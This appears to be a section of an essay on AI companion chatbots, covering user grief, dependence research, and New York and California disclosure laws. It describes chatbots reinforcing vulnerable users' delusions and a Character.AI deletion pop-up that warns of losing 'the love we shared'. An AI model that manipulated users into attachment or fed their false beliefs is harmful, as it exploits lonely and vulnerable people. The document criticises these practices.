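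Users of companion apps can grieve when a companion changes or the relationship ends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, discusses the grief that followed updates to Replika, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that people whose bonds with an AI end can suffer "genuine grief and identity disruption". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, notes that a new model can make a companion seem like someone else even when the account and conversation history stay the same. One user kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten.

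The comparison with a book fails because a reader can reopen a closed book and find the same text, but a user cannot return to the earlier version of a companion chatbot after an update.

But grief is compatible with make-believe. Roberts's point concerns what people think they owe the chatbot, and someone can be heartbroken at losing a companion without thinking that anyone has wronged it. Viewers mourn a cancelled series in the same way. His account can't easily explain guilt. If users feel that they are neglecting the chatbot, or that deleting it would hurt it, then they are no longer just pretending, or they no longer control the pretence.

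*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which Replika users saw the chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs, which made them feel that they and the chatbot had obligations to each other. *"Death" of a Chatbot* lists guilt among the harms that companion users report. Many users, perhaps most, may be engaging in make-believe, but some users' attachment seems to rest on a belief that could be false.

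### People who may really be mistaken

The main argument for reminding users that a chatbot is a machine is that some of them may not know it. The claim that users already know is based on adults who could describe their relationship with Replika quite clearly, and it may not hold for children, people who are confused, or people with delusions.

UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes the researcher Karen Shen as saying that some users don't know chatbots are not real "because they're so convincing". *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* mentions a 14-year-old Character.AI user who may have come to believe that the chatbot was real and who later died by suicide. According to Kokal's interview, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in notifications.

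A notice could correct the mistake of someone who has never realised that she is talking to software. The student experiment gives a further reason to tell people at the start. When participants thought that their partner was human, the language model's answers to the personal questions made them feel closer than real people's answers did (4.48, against 3.85). A company or a fraudster could therefore win people's affection quite easily by hiding that they are talking to a machine. Laestadius thinks that a chatbot should never lie about what it is, but she objects to repeating the fact to people who already know it.

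The wording of the notice matters more for users who know that they are talking to a machine but believe it has feelings. Laestadius told Kokal that a person can know something isn't human "but still maybe feel like it's still a bit sentient". The New York notice doesn't address this belief. A notice saying that the chatbot has no feelings might work better, since children who heard that a robot felt nothing credited it with much less of a mind. In one study, children also felt less close to the robot when it told them this itself. But adults may not believe a company that says its chatbot has no feelings, and philosophers still dispute whether such a claim is true.

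People with delusions are perhaps the hardest to help with a notice that the chatbot is a machine. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs and deepening the relationship while the user becomes more isolated. In a long conversation of this kind, a notice every three hours would have to counter hundreds of messages that suggest the opposite. Someone who believes her companion is a trapped mind might also read the notice as the company's attempt to silence it. Changing the chatbot's other messages seems more promising.

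California's law fits this argument better than New York's because it requires repeated reminders for children and a notice for anyone who would otherwise be misled. Its weakness is that children get the reminders only if the company knows they are minors. New York's law also covers children who lie about their age, but it reminds many adults of something they already know. Which law is better depends on how many users are mistaken and how many would be hurt, and nobody has good figures for either.

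### Who becomes dependent

Two studies of ChatGPT from 2025 looked at which users become dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged over 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. OpenAI ran the second study in parallel.

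In both studies, using ChatGPT was associated with less loneliness but also less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot, according to the newsletter article *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. Dependence was greatest among the people who spent the most time chatting. The trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the changes over the four weeks may have had other causes, such as the season. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not its length, so it is unclear whether longer conversations increased dependence or more dependent people chatted for longer.

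Loneliness seems to matter too. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using an AI companion and well-being was most positive among very lonely people. It also cites research that links heavy use, a lot of self-disclosure and weak support from other people to lower well-being. Many of the people who benefit most from a companion may therefore also be the most at risk.

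A trial with Replika gives a hint about the order of events. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika or played word games. The 2026 review of AI companions reports that 183 people did this daily for 21 days, and that the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. People who wanted social connection more saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the wish for company comes first and the human-like impression follows. A reminder works on the impression and leaves the wish where it was. (Four weeks after the trial, the word games had turned out to be more habit-forming than the chatbot.)

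People can also become dependent without looking for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a longitudinal OpenAI study in which participants at first preferred humans for emotional support, but a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose chatbot shifted their preference towards AI. The paper concludes that laws about companion apps miss most of the people affected.

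That may be too pessimistic about California, whose law covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. The law could well cover a general-purpose chatbot with a memory. New York's definition looks narrower. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions.

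A more practical problem is that few users may chat long enough to trigger the three-hour rule. Participants in the MIT trial exchanged about 11 messages a day on average (300,000 messages divided by 981 people and 28 days), which would hardly ever take three hours. Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every night could become quite dependent on it without ever triggering the rule.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes a different notice, which would appear when a conversation turns into emotional support. Nobody seems to have tested its effect on attachment either, but it would at least alert users that they have started to use the chatbot in this way, which they may not have noticed.

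### What users say helped them

Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by users who described themselves as addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. Some used it for role play and fantasy worlds, some treated it as a close friend or partner, and some couldn't stop asking it questions. They mentioned thinking about the chatbot constantly, feeling anxious when they tried to quit, and having problems with work, studies and relationships.

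These people already knew that they were talking to a machine. One wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me".

Some users said they had cut down on chatbot use by writing, gaming, drawing or taking up another hobby. For those who were emotionally attached, building relationships with real people helped most. This fits the view that people become attached to a chatbot because it meets a need, and let go more easily once something else meets that need. But this is weak evidence that the relationships caused the recovery, since someone who is already recovering may find it easier to make friends. People who post about addiction on Reddit are also not typical users, and those who quit without trouble had little reason to post.

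Shen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reminders in the chat and better AI literacy could help. UBC describes this as the researchers' own proposal, not as something users said had worked for them.

The posts also show companies encouraging attachment. When a user tries to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up asks whether she is sure and warns that she will lose "the love we shared". She can know that software wrote this and still find it hard to delete the account. Removing the pop-up would probably help her more than adding a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.
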